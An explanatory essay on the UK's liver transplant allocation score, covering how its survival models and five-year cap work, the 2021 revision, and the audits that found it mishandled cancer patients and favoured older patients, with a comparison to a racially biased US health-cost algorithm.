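### Zones, centres and UKELD

Until March 2018, each UK transplant centre got the first offer of any liver from a donor in its zone and chose which of its own patients would receive it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides from shortly before the change, explains that surgeons looked for a patient with the right blood group and body size, and most centres ranked those patients by UKELD. If the local centre turned the liver down, the next offer followed a rota of centres.

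A patient could therefore miss out on a liver because of the zone they lived in. Someone with a UKELD of 60 had no claim on a liver in the next zone, even if the sickest patient there scored 54, unless that zone's centre turned it down.

UKELD does not account for tumours, so doctors had to use their own judgement for patients with HCC, and they seem to have been generous. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes the transplants used to build the new score. HCC patients had waited a median of 72 days, compared with 95 days for other recipients, although their median bilirubin was lower, at 20 compared with 62.

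### Need, utility or benefit

NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group, which oversees liver policy, began to look at alternatives in 2007. Participants at a 2012 conference favoured ranking patients by transplant benefit, and in November 2013 the committee set up a working group to compare the options. According to NHSBT's allocation policy, the working group had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

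Counting from that day matters because a system judged only on survival after transplant does best by choosing the healthiest recipients and ignoring everyone who dies waiting. The UK was also well placed to share livers nationally. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a 2023 review, notes that the country has only seven liver transplant centres, which don't compete for money.

American researchers had already proposed a similar score in *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation*. The score compared a patient's expected lifetime over five years with and without a transplant. Their simulations suggested that it would save more than 2,000 life-years annually, but the US kept MELD.

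The UK working group simulated three national rules on the patients and donors of 2013. One ranked patients by need and another by benefit. The third, the utility rule, gave each liver to the patient with the longest predicted survival after a transplant.

| Rule | Deaths, or removals because the patient got worse | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| System in use in 2013 | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
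| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The group recommended the benefit rule. According to the slides for doctors, the new scheme could save 45 lives a year on the waiting list, but the need rule would have saved the same number. The benefit rule gained 75 patient-years over the need rule, or 1.4%, which is about three weeks for each of the 1,287 people in the simulation. Nearly 90% of the improvement in patient-years came from ranking everyone on one national list by need.

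The evidence for ranking by benefit rather than need is weaker still because the patient-years saved are themselves predictions. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the simulation used patients whose records had not been used to fit the models, which is a good safeguard against overfitting. But, as in the heart simulations, any error in the models affects both the ranking and the estimate of how many years it saves.

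The two rules gave such similar results because predicted survival after a transplant hardly varies. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients live for at least five years after a transplant, so most groups have an expected survival of about 4.5 years out of five. If every patient's figure were exactly 4.5, ranking by benefit would be identical to ranking by need. They conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers chose it over the old system because it also counts survival after the transplant.

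### From 28 facts to one number

The 2018 score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient's facts were:

- age, sex, disease group, year of joining the list and time spent waiting
- blood levels of creatinine, bilirubin, INR, sodium, potassium and albumin
- kidney support, a current hospital stay, earlier abdominal surgery, hepatitis C, diabetes, ascites and encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure)
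- for cancer patients, the highest AFP level, the size of the largest tumour and the number of tumours

The donor factors in the score were age, cause of death, body mass index, diabetes, the type of donor, whether the blood group matched the patient's exactly, and whether surgeons could split the liver between two people. The score did not include ethnicity. Checking its calibration by ethnicity would have been hard anyway, because the original waiting-list data contained only 82 Black patients without cancer and 19 with it.

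These facts go into two models. M1 predicts survival on the waiting list, and M2 predicts survival after a transplant with the liver on offer. Each has one version for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. NHS Blood and Transplant fitted M1 to 3,859 registrations of patients without cancer and 660 of patients with it, and M2 to 2,495 and 430 transplants respectively.

All four are Cox models, which start from the survival curve of a typical patient and raise or lower it according to how the individual differs. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), a computer science paper that uses the UK score as a test case, writes the formula as

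S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β · (x − μ))

S₀(t) is the typical patient's chance of being alive after time t, x lists the patient's characteristics, μ lists their typical values, and β lists their weights. The exponent is the hazard ratio, which is the patient's risk of death at any moment divided by the typical patient's.

Creatinine, for example, had a hazard ratio of 2.25 for each unit of its natural logarithm in the non-cancer version of M1. Doubling creatinine adds 0.69 to that logarithm, so it multiplies the hazard by 2.25^0.69, or about 1.75. If a typical patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, the same patient with twice the creatinine has a 68% chance (0.8^1.75).

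The patient's disease group is one of the facts in x. M1 sorts patients without cancer into nine categories, such as alcohol-related disease, hepatitis B, autoimmune disease and a previous transplant. Each category has its own hazard ratio and its own weight for bilirubin. Under the published coefficients, at a bilirubin of 62, about the median, a patient with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) has about 0.56 times the risk of an otherwise identical patient with alcohol-related disease, and one with metabolic liver disease has about 1.4 times the risk. At a bilirubin of 200, the ratios are about 0.9 for PSC and 0.7 for metabolic liver disease, so the patient with PSC now has the higher risk of the two.

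So the individual score still contains disease groups. It is more detailed than a flat rule because the effect of a diagnosis varies with the blood test results, but some of these effects are estimated from very few people. Only 79 of the registrations were for hepatitis B, and the confidence interval for that group's hazard ratio runs from 0.65 to 856.

The cancer version of M1 had the opposite problem. It was meant mainly to take account of tumours, but it estimated their effect very imprecisely. Each extra centimetre of tumour size multiplied the risk by 1.21, so growth from 2 cm to 5 cm multiplied it by about 1.8, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.2. The effects of AFP and the number of tumours were just as uncertain. The predictions still depended mostly on blood tests.

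The separate models for patients with and without cancer also have no link between their predictions for the same patient. A later audit found that a patient's predicted survival without a transplant can go up when doctors discover a tumour, because the patient moves from one M1 to the other.

The score is the expected number of days alive over the next five years under M2, minus the expected number under M1. Someone with 1,600 expected days with a transplant and 900 without one scores 700. In the slides from before the launch, an example patient with primary biliary cholangitis, another disease of the bile ducts, scores 690, and one with PSC scores 304.

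The two totals measure slightly different things. M2 counts failure of the new liver as a death, which lowers the score, though some of those patients survive with another transplant. M1 counts removal from the list because of worsening health as a death, which raises the score, though some of those patients live on for a while.

When a liver becomes available, the computer excludes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and ranks the remaining compatible patients from highest score to lowest. A type O liver goes first to type O patients, which gives them some of the protection that the simple heart policy lacked. NHSBT then offers the liver to the named patient at the top, and if the surgeon declines, to the next patient. Each new liver produces a new ranking because M2 depends on the donor. Since M1 doesn't, a patient's score changes only by as much as M2 does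 unless their health changes. Centres must send new test results for every patient at least every three months.

Some disease-group rules also apply before anyone calculates a score. Patients with sudden liver failure or hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, go ahead of the main list. People with "variant syndromes", such as porphyria and amyloidosis, have a separate list because their blood tests don't reflect how ill they are. A random draw sent 3% of livers to that list when the scheme began, and it now sends 10%. Patients on that list rank by waiting time.

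HCC patients have the same problem with blood tests, but NHSBT put them in the scored list instead of giving them a quota. Their share of livers therefore depended on how the cancer and non-cancer models compared.

### Patients who leave the list when they are sickest

M1 had the same problem as the American benefit models, which statisticians call informative censoring. Centres transplanted the sickest patients first, so the records of those still waiting look too healthy. Most UK patients leave the list through a transplant. Of 1,029 who joined in 2014–15, 74% had one within two years.

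NHS Blood and Transplant corrected for it with inverse probability weights, as Goudsmit and colleagues did. It fitted another model, using the same facts as M1, to predict when each person would get a transplant. If that model gave a patient a 75% chance of a transplant within six months and he is still waiting then, he counts as four people (1 ÷ 0.25). A few such patients can account for much of the total weight, which is one reason the confidence intervals are so wide.

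The weights can't correct for anything missing from the model, such as frailty, and this seems to have affected the version of M1 that the working group recommended in 2021. It gives patients in hospital 0.55 times the risk of outpatients with the same blood tests (interval 0.31 to 0.97). That is surely too low, probably because doctors found livers for the most dangerously ill hospital patients before they could die, and the weights didn't fully compensate. Hospital patients also do slightly worse after a transplant, with a hazard ratio of 1.20, so going into hospital lowers a patient's score in two ways, at least if the blood tests don't change.

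Only 5% of the 2014–15 patients were still waiting after two years, which left little data for M1's five-year survival predictions. Data were scarcest for patients with cancer.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 cancer patients would die within two years without a transplant, at a steady rate, and that the model's data follow only a few patients beyond that point. If none of those few dies, the survival curve stays flat at 70% until year five, and expected survival over the five years is 3.8 years. If deaths had really continued at 15 of the original 100 patients a year, the right figure would be about 3.1 years. The flat tail adds about eight months to predicted survival without a transplant, which lowers every such patient's score by the same amount.

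### The five-year cap

The score ignores anything that happens after five years. Two invented patients show the effect.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years in the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Expected years in the next five, without one | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1.0** | **2.3** |
| Expected remaining life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Expected remaining life without one | 6 | 2.5 |
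| **Gain over a lifetime** | **24** | **9.5** |

The older patient ranks first, with more than twice the score, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years of life. Better surgery couldn't change the order, because even if the 30-year-old were certain to survive the five years after a transplant, the gain over those five years would be only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 years. The younger patient can move ahead only if they become so much sicker that their expected survival without a transplant falls below 2.2 years.

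*New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (Walmsley, 2015), published three years before the scheme began, gives the response of PSC Support, a charity that represents people with PSC. Walmsley agreed that benefit was the best principle, but objected that a five-year limit understated what younger patients stood to gain.

According to Narayanan and colleagues, the designers chose five years because longer follow-up wasn't readily available. That was a fair reason in 2014, when they took the data for M2 from the registry. The most recent transplants in the data were from 2012, so many patients had less than two years of follow-up. By April 2021, when NHSBT collected the data for its revision, the earliest recipients had been followed for 15 years. M2 could then have covered a longer period, though M1 couldn't because hardly anyone waits that long.

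A somewhat longer cap might not help the younger patient much. If each patient's yearly risk of death stayed the same, a ten-year cap would give gains of 3.0 years for the 30-year-old and 5.2 years for the 65-year-old. Assuming constant risk favors the older patient, whose risk would rise with age, but the younger patient's advantage still comes mostly in later decades.

Removing the cap would cause the opposite problem. Suppose the 65-year-old will die next week without a transplant. The lifetime gain is then about 12 years, still less than the 30-year-old's 24, so the liver goes to the 30-year-old, who could have waited for years. Choosing how far ahead to count therefore means deciding whose claim is stronger, and better data wouldn't settle that.

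### The 2021 revision

The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that few livers were going to named HCC patients. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group set up another working group to see whether newer data would help. Adding patients who joined the list from 2013 to 2016 increased M1's cohorts from 3,859 to 6,467 registrations without cancer and from 660 to 1,387 with cancer.

The group then tested 14 versions of the score. Each simulation replayed the scheme's first full financial year, from April 2018 to March 2019, with 1,194 registrations and 559 livers. For each liver in turn, the computer scored every compatible patient on the list that day and gave the liver to the one with the highest score. Some people who had received a liver in reality didn't get one in the simulation, so the computer used M1 to estimate when they would have died and kept them on the list until then.

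The group compared deaths (including removals because of worsening health), expected patient-years, and the share of livers for which an HCC patient ranked first. The results are in a second NHS Blood and Transplant paper, whose main title is also *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The "baseline years" in the table are the years in which new patients were assumed to have joined the list when their scores were calculated, with the non-cancer year first.

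| Version | Data for M1 | Baseline years for M1 | Deaths or removals | HCC patient ranked first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in use) | Original | 2006; 2009 | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| 2 | Original | 2012; 2012 | 49 | 30 (5%) | 4,067 |
| 3 | Original | 2006; 2011 | 50 | 104 (19%) | 3,778 |
| 4 | Enlarged | 2006; 2009 | 51 | 15 (3%) | 4,131 |
| 5 | Enlarged | 2016; 2016 | 45 | 116 (21%) | 3,740 |
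| 6 | Original; enlarged for cancer | 2006; 2009 | 49 | 13 (2%) | 4,129 |
| 7 | Original | 2006–08; none | 51 | 82 (15%) | 3,867 |
| 8 | Original | 2009–12; none | 52 | 131 (24%) | 3,659 |
| 9 | Enlarged | 2006–08; 2009–12 | 47 | 98 (18%) | 3,826 |
| 10 | Enlarged | 2013–16; 2013–16 | 42 | 126 (23%) | 3,725 |
| 11 | Enlarged, outside survival curves | 2006–08; 2009–12 | 49 | 96 (17%) | 3,833 |
| 12 | Enlarged, outside survival curves | 2013–16; 2013–16 | 46 | 97 (17%) | 3,836 |
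| 13 | As 12, with M2 also updated | 2013–16; 2013–16 | 47 | 81 (15%) | 3,897 |
| 14 (recommended) | As 13, with fewer factors | 2013–16; 2013–16 | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

(NHSBT prints 16% for version 3, but 104 out of about 556 livers is 19%.)

Larger cohorts alone did not help cancer patients. Version 4 uses them, and the share of livers going to HCC patients fell from 5% to 3%. Version 5 uses the same cohorts with a different baseline year, and the share rose to 21%, a difference of 101 livers in one year with the same patients and donors.

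The models included the year in which each patient joined the list, but the data ended in 2012, so a patient who joined in 2018 had no matching year. The score therefore treated all new patients as if they had joined in the baseline year, the first year of the data. This was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with cancer, whose tumour records were incomplete before then.

For patients without cancer, 2006 was the highest-risk year in the model. Similar patients who joined in 2009 had an estimated 0.21 times the risk. For cancer patients, 2009 was one of the safer years, and those who joined in 2011 had 2.56 times the risk. These differences were probably mostly chance, since waiting lists don't become five times safer in three years. But the score used 2006 as the baseline for every new patient without cancer and 2009 for every new cancer patient, so the first group got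 the highest risk of any year and the second got a fairly low one. If the typical cancer patient had an 80% chance of surviving a year with the 2009 baseline, the same patient would have a 56% chance with the 2011 baseline.

The first three simulations fit this explanation well. Version 2 moves both groups to 2012, which cuts the estimated risk by about a third for patients without cancer and slightly less for those with it. The HCC share stays at 5%. Version 3 moves only the cancer patients, to the year when their risk was highest, and the share rises to 19%. The later versions are harder to explain. According to the published coefficients for the enlarged data, switching from version 9's baselines to version 10's should raise the risk for patients without cancer and lower it for cancer patients, yet the HCC share went up.

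The baseline year acts like the constant that Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues analysed, so testing M1's ranking accuracy separately on cancer patients and on other patients couldn't have revealed the error.

To choose among the versions, the group compared the HCC share with the waiting list, where 21% of patients had HCC. It rejected versions 1, 2, 4 and 6 for giving cancer patients too little priority, because their HCC share was below 10%, and versions 8 and 10 for giving them too much, because theirs was above 21%. This is close to requiring equal shares. The choice also overrode the scheme's original aims, since the four versions rejected for too few HCC patients had the four highest totals of patient-years, and version 10 had the fewest deaths.

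The group may still have been right, since it had good reasons to distrust the predictions. The patient-years are also suspect. NHSBT measured them with M1 from version 12, and version 12 ranks patients by those same predictions, so it should have come near the top. Instead, it had about 300 fewer patient-years than version 4.

The group preferred version 9 among the four that were left of the first ten. But version 9 treated new patients as if they had joined the list in the earliest years, which made little sense, and nobody trusted the survival curves after year two. Versions 11 to 14 therefore replaced the typical patient's curve with one based on outside data. For patients without cancer, the group took published death rates for someone with a MELD of 15 and applied them every day for five years. This curve is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the patient's disease doesn't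 get worse. For patients with cancer, the group used published survival for people with early HCC who were possible candidates for a transplant but never had one. These people may have been less healthy than those on the list, which would make the cancer curve too pessimistic. Both errors would raise the priority of HCC patients.

With these outside curves, the baseline year no longer mattered much, and versions 11 and 12 both gave 17% of livers to HCC patients. Updating M2 reduced this to 15%. The group recommended version 14, which also dropped the factors that weren't statistically significant, and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) updated the score on 4 October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. NHSBT's current policy lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient list no longer includes sex, potassium, encephalopathy, diabetes or waiting time,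 and the donor list no longer includes body mass index.

M2 for cancer patients had a concordance index of 0.70 in the original data, based on 430 transplants and about 30 factors. When refitted to a larger cohort of 1,033 transplants, it scored 0.61, so much of the earlier accuracy was probably due to overfitting.

Larger tumours still don't bring higher priority. In the recommended models, each extra centimetre multiplies the risk on the waiting list by 1.01 and the risk after a transplant by 1.10, so a patient whose tumour grows probably loses points. Consistent with this, HCC patients who received a liver in the simulation had a median tumour of 2.2 cm, against 2.5 cm for all HCC patients on the list. The American formula of Liu and colleagues gives patients much more priority as their tumours grow.

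The simulations are also a poor guide to what would happen in hospitals. The simulation of Version 1, the rule in force that year, predicted 49 deaths or removals, and 26 livers for HCC patients. There were 61 deaths or removals, and 66 HCC patients received livers. The simulation always gives the liver to the patient at the top, but in practice surgeons can decline an offer. After several refusals NHSBT lets centres choose the recipient, which is probably how many of the HCC patients got their livers. The simulation was off by 12 deaths or removals, more than the difference of 10 between the best and worst of the 14 versions, so small differences in simulated deaths were no basis for choosing between them.

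The results also raised a concern that version 14 would shift livers towards older patients. It gave a liver to 63% of listed patients in their sixties, compared with 55% in reality. For patients in their forties the figure fell from 38% to 31%, and for those in their thirties it was 38%, close to the real 39%. The group attributed the shift to HCC patients, who are older and were getting more livers. That can't be the whole explanation, because version 14 gave livers to 16 more HCC patients than in reality but to 39 more people aged 60 or over. Most of the extra older recipients must have come from choices between patients with the same disease, or between diseases other than cancer.

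## Audits of scores in use

Auditors take a score that already ranks patients and check its results for particular people. This is narrower than NHS Blood and Transplant's simulations, which replayed a whole waiting list.

Auditors can invent a patient, calculate the score, change one fact and calculate it again. If a 55-year-old with cirrhosis gets a tumour and nothing else changes, his predicted survival without treatment should fall, or at best stay the same. If it rises, something is wrong with the model, and the auditor can tell without any outcome data. Auditors can also start from real health records and compare the scores of two groups with a separate measure of how ill they are. This tests the score on the people it actually ranks, but the result is only as good as the separate measure.

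An auditor has to be able to calculate the score, and published tables may not be enough. NHS Blood and Transplant printed a hazard ratio for every term in M1, the model of survival on the waiting list. The original version for patients without cancer has one term for age and another for age squared, and the table gives the hazard ratio for age squared as 1.00. Coefficients of 0.002 and 0.003 would both produce that figure after rounding, but the resulting hazard ratios for a 60-year-old compared with a 30-year-old would differ by a factor of 15. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team made audits much easier by building a web page that calculates the score.

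### Adding a tumour to a simulated patient

Harrison also worked on the first prominent audit. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then recalculated their scores with cancer added. This raised their predicted survival without a transplant, typically by a factor of 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several. Patients with cancer therefore seemed to need a transplant less and became less likely to be offered a liver.

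A patient who could expect to live for 500 of the next 1,826 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one has a score of 1,100. If the ratio applies to expected days, a small tumour raises the expected days without a transplant from 500 to 1,040 and lowers the score to 560, before any change in predicted survival after the transplant.

The size of the effect varied a lot, and for small tumours the middle half of the ratios ran from 1.38 to 5.05. Since the score counts at most 1,826 days, a ratio of 5 is possible only for someone with less than a year to live, and most HCC patients aren't that ill. Someone whose liver works well enough for an expected 1,400 days can gain at most 30%. The ratios are good evidence that the score had the effect of cancer backwards, but they depend on the mix of invented patients and probably exaggerate the error for a typical person with HCC.

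Attia and colleagues also compared the prediction with what happened to real patients. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (interval 1.22 to 2.06). M1 had predicted the opposite, but the score itself could have caused part of the difference, because it rarely gave livers to cancer patients and a longer wait gives a tumour more time to grow.

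Their letter, published in March 2023, describes the 28-fact version of the score. NHSBT had replaced that version five months earlier, partly because of its effect on cancer patients.

### How two models produced the error

The versions of M1 for patients with and without cancer were fitted to different patients. The reference patient in the non-cancer version is a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related disease, a bilirubin of 62 and an INR of 1.4. In the cancer version he is 57, with a bilirubin of 22, an INR of 1.2 and one tumour of 2.6 cm. A patient who is found to have a tumour moves from the first version to the second, so every coefficient in his prediction changes at once.

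Some of these changes are large. In the original models, doubling a patient's creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, multiplies the predicted risk of death by 1.75 for patients without cancer but by only 1.10 for those with it. Doubling the INR multiplies the risk by 1.4 without cancer and 3.5 with it. The weak effect of creatinine in cancer patients has no obvious medical reason, and more likely arose because the cancer model had very few patients with failing kidneys to learn from. Only 16 of its 660 registrations were for people on kidney support, and only 27 were for people in hospital. The choice of baseline years added to the error.

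Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger than the others or healthier in other ways. The cancer patients were in fact older, with a median age of 58 against 53. They had healthier livers, but M1 already takes the blood tests into account, so the explanation would have to be something that nobody recorded.

The same essay compares the error with a well-known pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of complications for people with asthma. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have sent those patients elsewhere. Researchers noticed this before anyone used the model.

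Something similar may have happened to the liver score. NHS Blood and Transplant recalculated it with newer data for everyone on the list on 13 February 2020 and asked doctors on its working group whether the results made sense. The doctors thought the new scores fitted clinical opinion for patients with cancer but not for the rest. The statisticians traced the difference to longer predicted survival on the list for patients without cancer, which they suspected was due to a fall in waiting-list deaths. If deaths had fallen because centres were finding livers sooner, the new model would have predicted longer survival for these patients because they had been getting transplants sooner.

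Goudsmit and colleagues avoided the problem in their American study by fitting one model to both groups. At the same blood-test score, patients with HCC always had shorter average survival without a transplant. Earlier American work that they cite put these patients' risk of dying on the waiting list at about 1.5 times that of other patients. A single model can also get the effect of cancer wrong, but the effect is then one number, or a few, and a doctor will notice if it implies that cancer lengthens life. With two models, the effect is spread over two sets of coefficients and two survival curves. Each model can look reasonable alone, so somebody has to run the same patient through both to find the error.

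### The replies in The Lancet

The Lancet published two replies in July 2023. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. Their co-author Varuna Aluvihare had served on the working group that revised the score, as had Ian Rowe, a co-author of the audit.

According to a comment posted under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the defence of the score is that young people with cancer have more stable livers and don't do well after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. Another argument in its defence is that it reduced deaths on the waiting list.

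Both points may be true, but a stable liver should show up in the blood tests, which the audit held constant. Recurrence after a transplant is a reason to lower predicted survival with a new liver, not without one. It could justify giving these patients less priority, but it can't explain why adding a tumour lengthened their predicted survival. Allen and colleagues also report fewer deaths after 2018, but deaths could fall overall even if the score is wrong about one group.

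According to the comment, the critics wanted to use MELD instead. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out in the other letter that MELD has its own problems with cancer patients. They were right, and a switch to MELD would need something like exception points.

Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) answered under the same title. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the critics mentioned in passing during this exchange that M2, the model of survival after a transplant, seemed to do very little. Narayanan and colleagues compare this place of publication to the discussion page behind a Wikipedia article, which few of the public know exists.

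### Equal blood tests, unequal scores

PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes an audit, published in May 2024, of how the score treats age. The auditors calculated scores from the ages and blood tests of people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between December 2002 and November 2023, combined with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the UK list, with a UKELD of at least 49. The table gives medians, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

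| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| MELD | 16 | 16 |
| MELD 3.0, the latest US version | 18 | 18 |
| Expected days alive in the next five years, without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days alive in the next five years, with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by all three blood-test scores, but the older group's benefit score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from the waiting-list model. The groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant and by 26 days with one.

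An older patient could score high enough to make an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, when they were too healthy to qualify for the list on UKELD. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. The US and Eurotransplant rules did not rank patients by age.

The audit shows that the score favours older patients over younger ones with the same blood tests, but this is an error only if the older patients aren't more likely to die. UKELD and MELD don't include age, so their agreement can't show whether they are. Goudsmit and colleagues found that age was among the most important predictors of survival without a transplant in the US, so some difference is justified.

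The UK difference looks too big, though. If patients died at a steady rate, an expected survival of 263 days out of five years without a transplant would mean that about 75% of the older group died within a year, and 861 days would mean that about 30% of the younger group did. The risk of dying within a year is about 9% at a UKELD of 49, so 30% is believable at a UKELD of 56, but 75% is hard to believe. In the American benefit model, age also mattered much less than MELD, and less than albumin, cancer or sodium. The auditors warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of the UK predictions.

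Caution is also needed because the patients all came from one unit. Younger people with liver disease often have different diagnoses from older people, and M1 gives some of those diagnoses, such as PSC, a lower risk at typical bilirubin levels. Diagnosis may therefore explain part of the gap between the age groups. The auditors also report that death rates became equal across the age range after 2018, as livers moved from younger to older patients. Someone who thinks an allocation system should equalise the risk of dying on the list could reasonably call that a success.

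### Sarah Meredith and the Financial Times

Most patients first heard about this from journalists. In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Earlier that year, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* had reported that she joined the liver transplant list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital.

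Narayanan and colleagues describe the Financial Times's findings about Meredith, who learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked, and when she asked the health service to explain it, officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score and there was no appeal. She eventually found the web page that Harrison's team had built, where she could enter her details and see how much her age counted against her without having to understand a Cox model.

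In NHSBT's replay of 2018–19, the revised score gave livers to 38% of listed patients in their thirties. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, was therefore too sweeping in telling the newspaper that for patients under 45, however ill, "it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority. But the claim may well have been true for a young patient with a UKELD in the fifties.

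### Inputs and target variables

Narayanan and colleagues argue, using the liver score as an example, that an algorithm's target variable is often more important than its inputs. Public descriptions of the score list all 28 inputs prominently, as if readers could judge its fairness from the list. They also argue that removing sensitive inputs such as age, race or sex, as developers who worry about bias tend to do, usually doesn't work and often makes matters worse.

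The problem with the target here is the five-year cap, since what matters to a patient is how much longer they will live.

In her 2015 objection to the cap, Martine Walmsley of PSC Support wrote that a younger patient who dies loses more expected years of life, and that long waits at that age also damage careers and the chance of having a family. She was also concerned that NHSBT's modelling predicted fewer livers for young people, cancer patients and people with PSC in their first year on the list. The audits later examined two of those groups. She asked NHSBT to run the new ranking alongside real offers before relying on it, to assess its effect on younger patients, and to schedule at least three points in the first five years when it could change the scheme with patients involved.

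Narayanan and colleagues can't tell why the developers kept the cap in both 2018 and 2022. They suggest the developers may not have realised how much it affected younger patients, since a 2024 paper on the score lists the cap as a limitation without mentioning age.

The liver score only partly supports their argument, because age is also an input to M1, and M1 accounts for nearly all of the gap in the Scottish data. If NHSBT removed age from M1, patients with the same diagnosis and blood tests would have about the same predicted survival without a transplant, whether they were 30 or 65, and most of the gap would disappear. Lengthening the target from five years to ten would reduce the gap much less, as the arithmetic of the cap showed.

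However, older patients probably do die sooner on the list, so a model without age would underestimate their risk, and some of them would die waiting while livers went to people who could have waited longer. The essay calls removing age the easiest remedy to defend to non-experts, but doesn't favour it. It also suggests collecting better data, or requiring the score to maximise benefit while keeping recipients' ages close to a distribution that society considers fair. The second option would force a committee to state that distribution openly.

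The essay doesn't oppose prediction here, though one commenter objected that the old UK rule was also a statistical formula, so the complaint seemed to be just that the new one has more variables. The essay accepts that livers are scarce, that decisions are urgent and that the new system saves more lives than the old one. It objects that a formula simple enough for a doctor to check gave way to one that hardly anybody could question, and that it took years to notice what the new formula was counting.

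### A score that predicted spending

The American programme that predicted health spending is a clearer example of a badly chosen target. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited it in 2019 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals used the programme, which did not take race as an input, to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra help, such as more attention from nurses.

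"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compares the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores were automatically considered for a program of extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

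Yet Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who checked only the programme's calibration for spending would have found nothing wrong. The bias came from using cost as a proxy for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

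Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until no more swaps were possible. The swaps raised the Black share of the group that qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation assumes that the number of chronic illnesses is the right measure of need. If doctors had missed more illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap would be larger.

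They also trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of those scored in the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Only the target changed, so this is much stronger evidence than the liver score that the choice of target matters.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 84%, measured by the number of extra illnesses Black patients had at the same score. New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the product, telling the company to show that the programme did not discriminate or to stop using it.

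### From a wrong score to a lost liver

None of these audits counted how many patients were harmed. When a tumour lowers someone's score from 1,100 to 560, they lose out on a liver only if they would otherwise have been at the top of the list for an organ that their surgeon would have accepted. Whether they would have been at the top depends on who else was waiting that day. Attia and colleagues could use the score alone to show the direction of the error, but not how often it changed who received the liver.

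The score ranks patients only for livers from brain-dead donors. Centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, so patients with a low score could also get one of those. Cancer patients already relied on these livers more than others did. Among the transplants from 2009 to 2016 that NHSBT used to update the score, 34% of those for cancer used livers from such donors. For other patients, the figure was 18% between 2006 and 2016. A centre whose cancer patients were passed over because of their scores could give them more of these livers. That would reduce the harm to cancer patients but leave fewer for everyone else.

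The livers that younger patients or cancer patients missed went to other people, some of whom would have died without them. Krishna Menon, who co-wrote the reply defending the score and was president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change to favour one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". This is true of any fixed supply, but it does not justify a particular ranking, since a mistaken score can give a liver to someone who would gain much less from it than the patient who missed out. To measure that loss, an auditor would have to estimate how long both patients would have lived with and without the transplant, using models like the ones under audit.

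Obermeyer and colleagues faced a similar limit. They could count how many more illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score. But the programme only offered extra help, and they could not tell from their records how many of the people it passed over became sicker as a result.

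## Before-and-after evidence from waiting lists

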